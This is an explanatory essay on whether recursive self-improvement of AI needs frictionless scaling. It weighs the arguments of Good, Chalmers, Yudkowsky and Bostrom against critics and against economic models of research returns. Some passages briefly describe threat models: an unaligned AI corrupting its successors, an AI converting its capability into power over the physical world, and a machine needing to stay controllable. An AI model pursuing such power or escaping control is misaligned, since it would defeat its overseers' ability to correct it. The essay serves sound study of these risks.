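# Does recursive self-improvement of AI require frictionless scaling of intelligence, and what would limits on intelligence change?

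## What do recursive self-improvement, intelligence explosion and friction mean?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) helps make better AI, which then helps even more. Some researchers expect it to lead to an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI's own work on AI. Others expect this to be prevented by friction, which is anything that makes further improvement harder. For example, research may yield less and less for the same effort, a shortage of one input, such as computer chips, may slow the whole process, or intelligence may have a ceiling.

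### Good's argument

The classic argument for an intelligence explosion comes from the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) describes an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses every person at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine would design better machines than any person could. Since people had designed the machine itself, its designs would improve on it, and the improved machine would be a better designer still. The argument needs a chain in which one AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and so on, as Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, but Good left this repetition implicit. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine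 would then be the last invention people need ever make, so long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good's steps don't justify the word "unquestionably". They give a reason to think that each machine could design a better one, but they leave open how much better, how soon and with what resources. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of intelligence and its successors score 110, 115 and 117.5, with each gain half the size of the one before. Every machine in the series improves on its maker, but none ever reaches 120. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if the feedback runs into a bottleneck. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had already remarked in 2013 that many people doubted Good's claim of certainty.

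Good was less sure of his premises than of his conclusion. He thought it only "fairly probable" that, if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could get ultraintelligence for double the money. In an earlier version of the argument, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), he supposed that going from a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby to one with that of a baby Newton would take a "small percentage increase in cost". People would then educate the machine, teach it how it worked, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He also considered one form of friction, a "ceiling" on machine intelligence that would leave the machines useful but uninspired, but he thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists.

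### How developers build AI, and where AI can help

"The design of machines", which Good wrote of as one activity, is in practice a long series of jobs, and AI can take over some of them well before others.

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the developers' computers process an enormous body of text and adjust the weights until the network is good at predicting what comes next. Post-training then makes the network useful. Developers give it examples of good answers, or let it attempt tasks and adjust the weights to favour whatever scored highly. The scores come from an evaluator, which may be software tests, a proof checker, another AI model or a person. Inference is running the finished network to answer a question or carry out a job. All of this uses computing power, or compute.

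Most research compute goes into experiments, which are trial runs that show which ideas work before the developer commits to an expensive final run. Cunningham and his co-authors cite an estimate that OpenAI spent 90% of its 2024 research compute on experiments and 10% on final training runs. So even if an AI speeds up coding, researchers still spend much of the process waiting for trial runs to finish.

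*When AI builds itself* (June 2026), an essay by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, divides AI development into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the computers and monitor training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose what to try next. AI can contribute to both by writing code, producing training data, grading other models' answers, and running or proposing experiments. Anthropic reported that Claude could already match or outperform skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment but still lagged well behind them in choosing goals.

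The research is similarly uneven. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and sorts them by what the AI system improves: its behaviour in use, its own training, its evaluator, or the process of AI research. In nearly all the papers, the system improves against a fixed, external evaluator, and people audit the outcome. Self-training works where a computer can check the answers, as in code and mathematics, and degrades where it cannot.

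### Three quantities

Developers can get a more capable system by using more compute or by using compute more efficiently. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute they need to reach a given level of performance. If last year's methods needed 900 units of compute to reach some level and this year's need 300, efficiency has tripled. One widely used estimate puts the yearly gain for pretraining at about that rate. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 by 2026, which means efficiency doubled roughly every nine months.

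Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A company that doubles its chips and triples its efficiency has six times the effective compute, and should get about the same performance as if it had used six times the chips with its old methods. Many past improvements in method have helped mainly in very large training runs, so a company whose stock of chips stopped growing would probably gain less from further improvements than the formula implies.

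The remaining quantity, elasticity, comes from economics. It is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. If the elasticity of discoveries to researchers is 0.5, then 1% more researchers make 0.5% more discoveries, and twice as many researchers make only about 41% more. Elasticities are useful for studying feedback loops because they multiply along a chain. If 1% better algorithms raise an AI system's capability by 2%, and each 1% of capability raises the output of AI research by 0.3%, then 1% better algorithms lead to 0.6% more research output. Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends on the size of that increase and on how much harder the next idea is to find.

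### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

Whitfill and Cunningham, in a note for METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of leading AI systems, found that everyone uses RSI to mean some feedback from AI's capabilities to its improvement, but people disagree about how much feedback the term requires. Some, including Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, count any feedback as RSI. Nathan Lambert uses the term only for feedback strong enough to make growth super-exponential, meaning that the percentage growth rate itself keeps rising. (A savings account grows exponentially if it pays 5% every year, and super-exponentially if the rate keeps climbing, from 5% to 6% to 8%.) Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote the Anthropic essay, mean full automation, in which an AI system designs and develops its successor with no human help.

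Confusion over the term can lead people who agree on the facts to disagree about whether recursive self-improvement (RSI) has begun. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that Anthropic saw early signs of "AI contributing to speeding up the research and development of AI itself", and called this RSI. A month later, Anthropic used the same term for full automation in its essay and wrote, "We are not there yet." Clark has since distinguished a "maximalist" version of RSI, in which AI designs its own successor, from a "prosaic" one, a compounding speed-up in the productivity of AI companies. Cunningham (2026) quotes both in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a survey that runs from Good to the present. Chen and her co-authors set the threshold at systems that rewrite their own standard of what counts as better.

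The loosest sense of recursive self-improvement is the safest, because it leaves the disputed questions open. Ord uses this sense, which includes cases where humans still do almost all of the work and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. Stronger ideas then need separate names. Cunningham and his co-authors use "self-sustaining acceleration" for AI progress that keeps speeding up while outside inputs, such as human researchers and chips, stay constant. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for a capability that reaches infinity in finite time, which happens in some equations. "Singular growth" is a better name for this, because an explosion in the ordinary sense is a very rapid escalation and doesn't have to reach infinity. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes singular growth will literally happen.

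### Five separate claims

Talk of an intelligence explosion tends to run together five claims:

1. Feedback exists. AI does some of the work of making better AI.
2. The feedback accelerates progress in AI.
3. The acceleration would continue without more people or chips.
4. The process ends far above human level.
5. The process is dangerous.

Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the next. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, and most technologies probably feed back into their own improvement in a similar way. Acceleration requires more than this feedback, and it can also happen just once. If AI tripled the speed of research and then gave no further boost, progress would jump to a new pace and stay there. Acceleration at a growing company is also weak evidence of self-sustaining acceleration, because AI companies have been rapidly adding staff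 and chips, which account for some of any speed-up.

Self-sustaining acceleration could begin with systems below human level at most things and stop before they passed it. Decades of steady progress might also carry AI far beyond people without an explosion. "Far above human level" is ambiguous too. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) distinguishes an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence. A mind of ordinary human ability that ran a thousand times faster would do a year's thinking in under nine hours, yet it might never have a thought that was beyond a person. Ord makes a related complaint about recent economic models of RSI, in which AI becomes cheaper to run and so more plentiful, but no cleverer. He suggests calling the result a labour explosion.

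Ord treats the dangers of RSI separately from its growth dynamics. RSI might speed up work on AI capabilities relative to work on safety. It might also let a single unaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, corrupt every later system. To do this, the AI would need enough control over how its successors were made, but they would not have to arrive ever faster.

### Three kinds of friction

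Diminishing returns mean that each further improvement takes more research effort than the last. Someone picking apples starts with the low branches, then needs a ladder, and ends up spending an hour on the few at the top. In AI, diminishing returns most affect the claims about acceleration. If every new generation of AI doubles the research effort available, but the next improvement of the same size takes twice as much effort to find, progress continues at a steady speed. Given enough time, AI may still end up far above human level, unless the gains shrink as they did in the series that never reached 120.

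A bottleneck is a scarce input that limits progress however plentiful the other inputs are. If a bakery's only oven is full, hiring another baker won't produce more bread. Human review became a bottleneck at Anthropic when AI began to produce more code than its engineers could check. Compute for experiments could limit progress in the same way on a larger scale. Bottlenecks most weaken the claim that acceleration would continue without more people or chips, because that claim rules out adding more of either. They are a weaker objection to the possibility that AI ends up far above human level, because more capable AI can earn money to buy chips, and progress may then continue as fast as factories and power stations allow.

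A ceiling is a level of capability that cannot be passed, either in principle or with given resources. A noughts-and-crosses player who never makes a mistake has reached one and cannot improve with more study. Parts of an AI system can also have ceilings. Cunningham and his co-authors observe that if the low-level code that runs a network gets 50% of the performance its chips could theoretically deliver, that performance can at most double. Other algorithms have improved by many factors of ten and may still have far to go, so a ceiling on one component need not limit the whole system.

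A ceiling on intelligence itself could threaten the claim that the process ends far above human level, depending on how high the ceiling is. It would have little effect on how fast AI approaches it. Ord compares this to an S-curve, on which growth looks explosive for a long stretch before it flattens, and the flat part may be many orders of magnitude above the start.

No kind of friction is a reason to doubt that feedback exists, and none settles whether RSI is dangerous. Steep diminishing returns would give people more time to notice and correct mistakes. A ceiling near human level would rule out a machine that outthinks everyone, but it would still allow a great many fast, cheap copies of a machine that thinks as well as a capable person, and those copies could have the wrong goals.

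## Does the case for an intelligence explosion assume frictionless scaling?

Critics often object that an intelligence explosion could happen only if AI kept improving itself without friction. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert makes this objection in *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 essay in his newsletter Interconnects. In his view, recursive self-improvement assumes that AI models can keep producing better models, that each round brings a bigger improvement than the last, and that the process never loses efficiency. He thinks friction undermines all three assumptions, so progress will be closer to linear than exponential.

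One early argument leaves friction out. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, traces it to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff and quotes a short version that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Suppose researchers need two years of work to double the speed of computers. If the researchers are AIs running on those computers, they finish the next doubling in one year, the one after that in six months, and so on, and speed becomes infinite after four years. Some friction would only delay this. If every doubling took 50% more work than the last, the total would be eight years instead of four. But the calculation also assumes that speed has no upper limit, and Chalmers points out that the laws of physics impose one.

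Yudkowsky later marked his 1996 article "obsolete". In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he calls this kind of calculation "fully naive" and keeps only its qualitative lesson, that research should go much faster if researchers can use the results to speed up their own thinking.

### What the main arguments need

Chalmers's own argument is more careful. Its most contested stage starts with an AI slightly more intelligent than any person and ends with one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. It runs roughly as follows:

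1. People build an AI that is more intelligent than they are. Call the size of the gap one step.
2. Any AI that is a step above its maker can design a successor at least a step above itself.
3. Each AI uses this ability, unless a disaster, a shortage of resources or a lack of motivation prevents it.
4. Enough steps add up to an intelligence far beyond any person's.

The second premise follows from what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: more intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Without this thesis the argument fails, because AI could stall, like the series of machines that never reached 120. The AI researcher Drew McDermott made this objection, and Chalmers replies in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012) that his definitions already exclude steps below a fixed size. That answers the objection formally, but it doesn't show that AIs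 could keep taking steps of that size. Chalmers accepts this, and says the success of his argument may depend largely on the proportionality thesis.

Even so, the thesis is much weaker than an assumption of frictionless scaling. It concerns only the size of each step, so each step could take more work than the last and AI would still get there eventually. To argue that it would get there soon, Chalmers adds that these AIs would run on hardware much faster than brains. The steps also don't have to get bigger, though Lambert supposes they do. And the thesis needs to hold only for some type of AI and for a limited number of steps, perhaps 100. If each step adds 10%, 49 steps would give a hundredfold rise.

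Yudkowsky asks how much an AI gains when it uses its abilities to improve itself, which he calls the return on cognitive reinvestment. He introduces the idea with a nuclear chain reaction, though he warns that he isn't arguing by analogy. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split further atoms. The average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to is called k. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. In the first artificial chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, k was only 1.0006, yet the reaction doubled every two minutes until the physicists shut it down. Some neutrons escaped from the pile without splitting anything, but k already accounts for them, so a chain reaction can grow despite losses if they are small enough.

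The speed of a feedback loop also depends on its generation time, the time each turn takes. A small share of the neutrons in the Chicago reactor emerged after a delay, and the reaction could not grow without them. If the neutrons that emerged at once had given a k of 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

Yudkowsky's case for a fast intelligence explosion needs four premises:

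1. An AI can improve itself greatly by doing better computer science than its human makers.
2. It can do so with computing power that it already has or can quickly get, without waiting for new chip factories.
3. It can keep reinvesting the gains until it is far better than people at solving problems.
4. It can turn this advantage into power over the physical world.

The first three premises amount to a k well above 1 and a short generation time. This is a stronger assumption than Chalmers makes, since he allows decades for the same stretch. But Yudkowsky treats the size of the returns as an open problem and considers two alternatives to an explosion. In an "intelligence fizzle", exponentially more work brings only steady gains, and progress soon peters out. In an "intelligence combustion", AI speeds up gradually along with the world economy. Yudkowsky also requires less of the starting AI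 than Good does. He thinks an AI that was very good at computer science could start the process without surpassing people at everything else, and he guesses that the process could begin well below that level.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom went further and wrote friction into his equation. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, sets out the model from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014):

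$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving the AI, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of this effort it takes to raise the AI's intelligence by one unit, so it measures friction. The argument is then:

1. Intelligence grows at the rate that the equation gives.
2. Past a certain point, the AI does most of the work of improving itself, so optimization power rises with its intelligence.
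3. Recalcitrance stays low while this happens.
4. Intelligence therefore rises explosively.

Bostrom calls the point in the second premise "the crossover", in a passage quoted on economist Robin Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias. The third premise concerns returns, and how strong it must be depends on the conclusion. Suppose that doubling an AI's intelligence doubles the optimization power it supplies. Constant recalcitrance then gives exponential growth, which may be quite slow. Thorstad notes that at 2% a year, a thousandfold rise takes almost 350 years. Bostrom gets his explosion by assuming that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that an AI twice as intelligent is twice as easy to improve. Intelligence then doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

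That version goes beyond frictionless scaling by assuming that improvement gets easier as it goes on. The equation doesn't require this. If an AI with four times the intelligence were twice as hard to improve, it would still apply four times the effort and so gain twice as many units of intelligence per year.

### Do improvements become too hard to find?

Thorstad argues that nobody has given good enough reason to expect an intelligence explosion, though he doesn't argue that one is impossible. He questions the claim that the general intelligence of self-improving AI will keep growing at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above ours. He says such a strong claim needs strong evidence because fast growth so often stops. For example, in 1960 von Foerster and colleagues modelled world population growth and projected an infinite population by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations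 projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion.

Yudkowsky would reply that sceptics are also making a bold claim, because he sees no known reason why building intelligence should suddenly become much harder just above the human level. This is a fair answer to someone who expects progress to stop there, but it is less effective against Thorstad, whose argument only needs returns to fall somewhere during an increase in intelligence of several orders of magnitude.

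Thorstad expects falling returns mainly because good ideas become harder to find once the easy ones are taken. In the 1950s, pharmaceutical companies got more than forty approved drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they got less than one. Using AIs as researchers wouldn't make ideas easier to find, because the difficulty lies in the problem and not in whoever works on it.

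Thorstad is right that ideas become harder to find, but AI could increase the number of researchers and make them more capable. If research effort grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas, progress can still speed up. Thorstad observes that many defenders of an intelligence explosion include falling research productivity in their models.

The two sides also read the history of computer chips differently. Bostrom took it as evidence that recalcitrance falls, because computing capacity had doubled about every 18 months and he supposed that the effort behind this was roughly constant. Thorstad disagrees that effort was constant, since chipmakers needed an eighteenfold increase in research effort to maintain that pace between 1971 and 2014. He takes this as evidence that recalcitrance rises.

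The correction is sound, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Bostrom defined recalcitrance as the effort needed for one more unit, but Thorstad counts the effort for one more doubling. A doubling in 2014 added far more transistors than a doubling in 1971. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts rose about three-million-fold over that period, so the effort per extra transistor fell by a factor of more than 100,000. If transistor counts measured intelligence, Bostrom's model would still give an explosion with the corrected figures.

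Thorstad's better objection is that growth in computing power doesn't bring proportional growth in intelligence. Transistor counts rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

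The computer scientist Ed Felten made the same point about chess in 2018, on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Over more than thirty years, the computing power and the algorithms behind chess programs both improved exponentially, while the programs' Elo rating, the standard measure of chess skill, rose in a straight line. Felten asked what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess, so that an AI improved at a speed proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence. Its intelligence after time *T* would then grow roughly as *T* log *T*, which is barely faster than a straight line.

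How quickly an AI improves itself depends heavily on the returns. Suppose an AI starts with an intelligence of 10 on some scale and at first gains one point a year. The table shows how long it would take to reach 1,000 under different returns.

| How the AI's speed of improvement changes | Time to go from 10 to 1,000 |
|---|---|
| It never changes | 990 years |
| It rises with the logarithm of intelligence, as in Felten's example | about 395 years |
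| It rises in proportion to intelligence, as with constant recalcitrance | about 46 years |
| It rises with the square of intelligence, as when recalcitrance falls in Bostrom's model | just under 10 years |

In Felten's case, intelligence never stops growing and each gain speeds up further improvement, but a hundredfold rise in intelligence only triples the speed of improvement, which is too little acceleration to call an explosion.

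It is hard to know which row describes AI. Chalmers concedes that whenever his argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some other, such as a logarithmic one. Elo ratings are already logarithmic. A 100-point lead gives a player an expected score of 64% however strong the players are, so when a rating rises linearly, the odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. The argument depends on how much faster AI research goes when the AI doing it improves, which neither Elo ratings nor transistor counts measure. Felten found it "very plausible" that designing machines is like chess, but admitted that nobody can be sure.

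Chalmers offers little direct evidence on this. His main example is that a fairly small advantage in design ability over an average person let Alan Turing design a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad makes two good objections. The example comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, so it can't show that returns stay high through many rounds of improvement. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but couldn't have designed a computer.

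Bostrom's remaining reasons for low recalcitrance are weak too. He suggested that an AI that had just reached human level might improve quickly by running on more hardware or by absorbing something like the whole Library of Congress. A commenter in *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's discussion of his chapter, pointed out that developers would probably have used up such easy gains on the way to human level. This has happened with text, since developers already train their models on enormous amounts of it. Bostrom also suggested that a single clever insight might be enough. This is possible, but as Thorstad says, Bostrom gave no evidence that it is likely.

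Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen thought that science has a "complexity brake", meaning that the more scientists learn about intelligence, the harder it becomes to learn more. Lambert endorses the idea and quotes a summary that supports it by noting that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900 and have declined since. The decline is weak evidence, because the figure would also fall if a smaller share of people became inventors or if each patent covered more.

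Allen's argument also assumes that progress in AI depends on understanding intelligence. Chalmers, answering a similar objection from the engineer Igor Aleksander, notes that machine learning could produce human-level AI without anyone having a complete theory of the mind. This reply doesn't apply to Lambert's version of the argument, which is about the complexity of the AI systems themselves. In his experience, building a leading language model keeps getting more complicated.

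### What can evolution tell us about returns?

Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns is the evolution of the human brain. Natural selection is slow and blind, but it kept making our ancestors more intelligent, with no sign that each gain took much longer than the one before. *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* had taken to evolve from *Australopithecus*. The gains also didn't need enormously more hardware, since human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzees' brains. Yudkowsky argues that if steady selection pressure from outside the brain could achieve this, an AI that used its growing intelligence to improve itself should improve faster and faster.

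The brain's energy use also supports his reading of the record. The brain uses around 20% of the body's energy, and when more efficient ways of thinking evolved, brains could have shrunk and done the same work with less energy. They grew instead, which suggests that extra thinking was still worth the energy it used.

The second is about mutations, which spread only if they help enough. In a population of 100,000, a mutation that improves fitness by 3% has about a 6% chance of spreading to everyone, which would take around 768 generations. Mutations with much smaller benefits would spread far more slowly, and usually not at all. If each improvement to the brain had brought much less benefit than the last, brain evolution would have nearly stopped.

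Yudkowsky acknowledges several weaknesses in this evidence. Competition among our ancestors probably depended increasingly on intelligence, so later periods may have involved stronger selection for it than earlier periods of the same length. Fitness is also different from intelligence. If everyone wanted the cleverest mate, a tiny mental advantage could have brought a huge reproductive one, but an AI trying to improve its own code gets no such bonus.

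The evolutionary record may also be unrepresentative, because observers exist only on planets where intelligence evolved, however unlikely that was. Yudkowsky thinks this matters little for the evolution of apes into humans, because that period was too short to have contained an extremely unlikely step.

The problems that are hard for evolution also differ from those that are hard for engineers. Evolution has almost never produced a freely rotating wheel, which engineers can make easily. Yudkowsky infers that engineers should generally have an easier time than evolution did. Even if he is right, engineers might not make steady gains where evolution did.

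A more serious problem is that the evolutionary record stops at human intelligence. As Thorstad argues about the Turing example, high returns over one part of a curve don't show that returns stay high further along. Evolution gives us good reason to doubt that intelligence becomes drastically harder to improve just below human level, but much weaker reason to think that the next hundredfold improvement would be as easy.

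### Could the rest of the process hold AI back?

Other objections concern parts of the process that more intelligence might not speed up. Thorstad gives the example of a program in which nine-tenths of the work can be sped up and the rest can't. However fast that nine-tenths runs, the whole program gets at most ten times faster. He adds that making better hardware involves mining materials, building factories and generating power, and that one step that is hard to speed up could delay everything.

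This is a good reason to expect an explosion to slow down eventually, but a tenfold speed-up of AI research would still be an enormous change. Yudkowsky replies that an intelligent agent, unlike a pile of uranium, looks for ways around an obstacle. If new chips took too long to get, an AI would work on its software first. That helps only if the software can be improved enough, which Thorstad doubts because computer scientists have worked on some of these algorithms for a very long time.

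Lambert bases his bottlenecks on his knowledge of how people build language models. One is that AI is good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty of good post-training lies in the last 1–3% of performance. Another is that each added AI agent helps less. A researcher can gain a lot from running three or four agents at once, and some can use thirty or forty, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. The agents are also similar, so they tend to have the same ideas. Finally, people will still decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of computing power.

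Several of these limits apply to people directing AI and would loosen if AI learned to choose its own tasks, though Lambert expects AI managers to run into the same problem. Yudkowsky's comparison with human science is a partial answer. People also duplicate one another's work, and they spend years at school learning what others already know, whereas developers can copy a trained AI. AIs might exchange ideas directly instead of through speech. This suggests that a large population of AIs could be more productive than the same number of people, but thousands of similar minds would still have similar ideas.

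Lambert doesn't think these losses will stop AI from improving. He says AI models are already improving themselves and grants that they could soon be able to replace most remote workers, but he rejects a fast takeoff. Chalmers, who allows decades for AI to go from just above human level to far beyond it, could accept nearly all of Lambert's frictions.

In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued that what people can do depends mostly on the language, tools and knowledge around them, so a better brain would achieve little on its own. He also argued that science is already an example of recursive self-improvement, because it produces tools that make for better science, and that it has advanced at a roughly steady pace while the resources going into it have grown exponentially.

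Chalmers had already answered a version of the first argument by saying that if culture is essential to intelligence, developers can give an AI a culture by surrounding it with other intelligent systems. On the second, Yudkowsky suspects that Chollet describes many fields of science accurately, though he puts much of the blame on how scientists organise themselves. But he points out that all this progress came from brains of essentially the same design. Scientists have never been able to use their discoveries to give themselves larger or faster brains, and an AI could do the equivalent. The returns might still be low, but the history of science is a poor guide to what would happen if researchers could improve themselves.

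### What is missing from Good's argument?

When Chalmers discussed these ideas at Berkeley, a teacher in the audience suggested that the argument might also apply to teaching. A superteacher would be someone who surpasses every existing teacher. Since training teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion.

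This argument has the same form as Good's, but hardly anyone would accept its conclusion. A teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and a human brain can learn only so much. A defender of Good can reply that designing AI is different because the designer can change the machine itself. That may well be true, but it is a claim about returns that needs its own evidence. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine provides none, so the definition alone doesn't establish that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

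The later arguments all allow for some friction, so pointing to it doesn't refute them either. A critic of Chalmers has to show that the gains shrink quickly enough to add up to little. A critic of Yudkowsky has to show that k stays below 1 or that each turn of the loop takes a long time. Showing that recalcitrance rises as fast as optimization power would be enough to refute Bostrom.

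## How strongly can returns diminish before acceleration stops?

Solomonoff's doublings of computer speed would keep getting faster even if each took 50% more work than the last, but they would slow down if the work grew quickly enough. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use a simple model to find the threshold between the two cases.

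Suppose an AI researcher runs on a fixed stock of chips and writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two copies. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two copies need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four copies need four and a half months. The work triples each time while the workforce only doubles, so progress slows. If the papers needed went 2, 4, 8 instead, every doubling would take two months. If the number of papers grew by less than a factor of two each time, each doubling would take less time than the last.

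Returns can therefore diminish steeply without stopping acceleration. The actual limit is somewhat stricter, because doubling the number of researchers rarely doubles progress.

### The Jones equation

To allow for this, most researchers use an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain the growth of technology in a whole economy. Ord writes it as:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

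*A* is the level of technology, which in models of AI usually means algorithmic efficiency, and *dA/dt* is the speed at which it rises. *L* is the amount of research labour. The other three symbols are constants:

- δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher.
- λ (lambda) measures how well researchers work side by side. It is at most 1, because they duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress 52% faster.
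- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the percentage growth that a fixed group of researchers can achieve falls by 29% each time *A* doubles.

Any β above zero means diminishing returns. If the number of researchers never changed, percentage growth would sink towards zero. Jones explained that this hadn't happened because better technology had also let the population grow, which supplied more researchers.

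AI could supply them much sooner. If AI does all the research, the amount of labour depends on the computing power available for it, *C*, and on how efficiently the AI uses that power, so *L* = *C* × *A*. Putting this into the equation gives:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

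If the stock of chips stays fixed, only *A* to the power λ − β changes on the right-hand side. As efficiency rises, growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, stays steady if they are equal, and slows down if β is larger. So acceleration stops when β reaches λ, although returns diminish whenever β is above zero.

If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, then each time efficiency doubles, the extra AI labour makes progress 52% faster and the greater difficulty makes it 29% slower. Growth is about 7% faster on net, so each doubling takes 0.933 times as long as the one before. If β is 0.75 instead, the greater difficulty slows progress by 41%, which outweighs the extra labour. Each doubling then takes 1.11 times as long as the last, and the tenth takes about 2.5 times as long as the first.

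The table shows how long a thousandfold rise in efficiency would take in each case if the first doubling took six months, and how long it would take with a fixed number of researchers.

| | AI labour grows with efficiency (λ = 0.6) | The number of researchers stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5 | 3.7 years | 37 years |
| β = 0.75 | 8.3 years | 132 years |

In the top left-hand case, growth accelerates and the equation reaches infinity after about seven and a half years, but only because it ignores generation time and lets every improvement feed back at once. In the bottom left-hand case, growth slows down from the start. Yet the time needed for a thousandfold rise differs between the two cases by a factor of little more than two, while the feedback itself changes that time by a factor of ten or more. Showing that β was slightly above λ would therefore rule out self-sustaining acceleration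 but not very rapid progress.

The step from efficiency to labour treats AI researchers as interchangeable units. This is Tadepalli's main objection to the Jones model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). The model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The objection is serious for copies of a weak AI, but less so for copies of one that can already match a leading researcher. The model also errs in the other direction by leaving out any rise in the AI's intelligence, so Ord regards it as something of a lower bound.

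### The returns ratio

The returns ratio, λ/β, is the usual summary of the two constants. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Progress accelerates if the ratio is above 1, and it is 1.2 in the first example and 0.8 in the second.

Many authors call this ratio *r*, but definitions of *r* vary. Forethought uses it for λ/β, and Ord uses it for the exponent 1 + λ − β. Both pass 1 at the same point, so either shows whether progress accelerates, but their values can differ. In the first example, *r* is 1.2 by one definition and 1.1 by the other.

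How sharply progress speeds up or slows down depends on the difference between λ and β, not their ratio. Forethought illustrates a ratio of 0.7 with doublings that each take 35% longer than the last, but this assumes that λ is 1. If λ were 0.6, the same ratio would make each doubling only 20% longer. Even with the 35% slowdown, AI software whose first doubling took a month would be about 30 times better in a bit under a year.

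### What the record of past research suggests

Nobody can yet measure the returns ratio for fully automated AI research, so the estimates are based on research done by people. The simplest method is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency grows by 12% a year and effort by 10%, the ratio is 1.2. This method is exact only when both growth rates are steady.

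For the US economy as a whole, the ratio looks far too low for acceleration. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found that productivity grew by 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014, while research effort, measured as a number of researchers, grew by 5.15% a year. They estimated that β is about 3.1 if λ is 1, which makes the returns ratio 0.32. With those values, each doubling in a fully automated field would take over four times as long as the one before.

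Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, reanalysed the data and got a similar ratio, about 0.25, but found the evidence for it weak. Productivity and the number of researchers both rose so smoothly that the effects of λ and β are almost impossible to separate. The 66 years of data are worth about three independent observations for that purpose. The data don't rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that extra researchers made no difference. The low ratio is believable only if there are other reasons to think that researchers drove the growth.

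The three researchers, all then at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, also studied software, where the ratios are higher. Their best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They measured effort by the number of tests the project ran each day, and efficiency by how little computing power the program needed to play at a given strength. Between 2013 and 2024, efficiency grew by 55% a year and effort by 23%. Dividing the first by the second gives a ratio of 2.4. A statistical model that didn't assume steady growth gave a λ of 0.39, a β of 0.48 and a ratio of only 0.83.

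The choice of method moved the estimate from well above the threshold to just below it, and the margin of error on 0.83 includes 1. Test runs are also closer to computing power than to labour, so the figure may be a poor guide to what would happen if the number of AI researchers grew without more chips.

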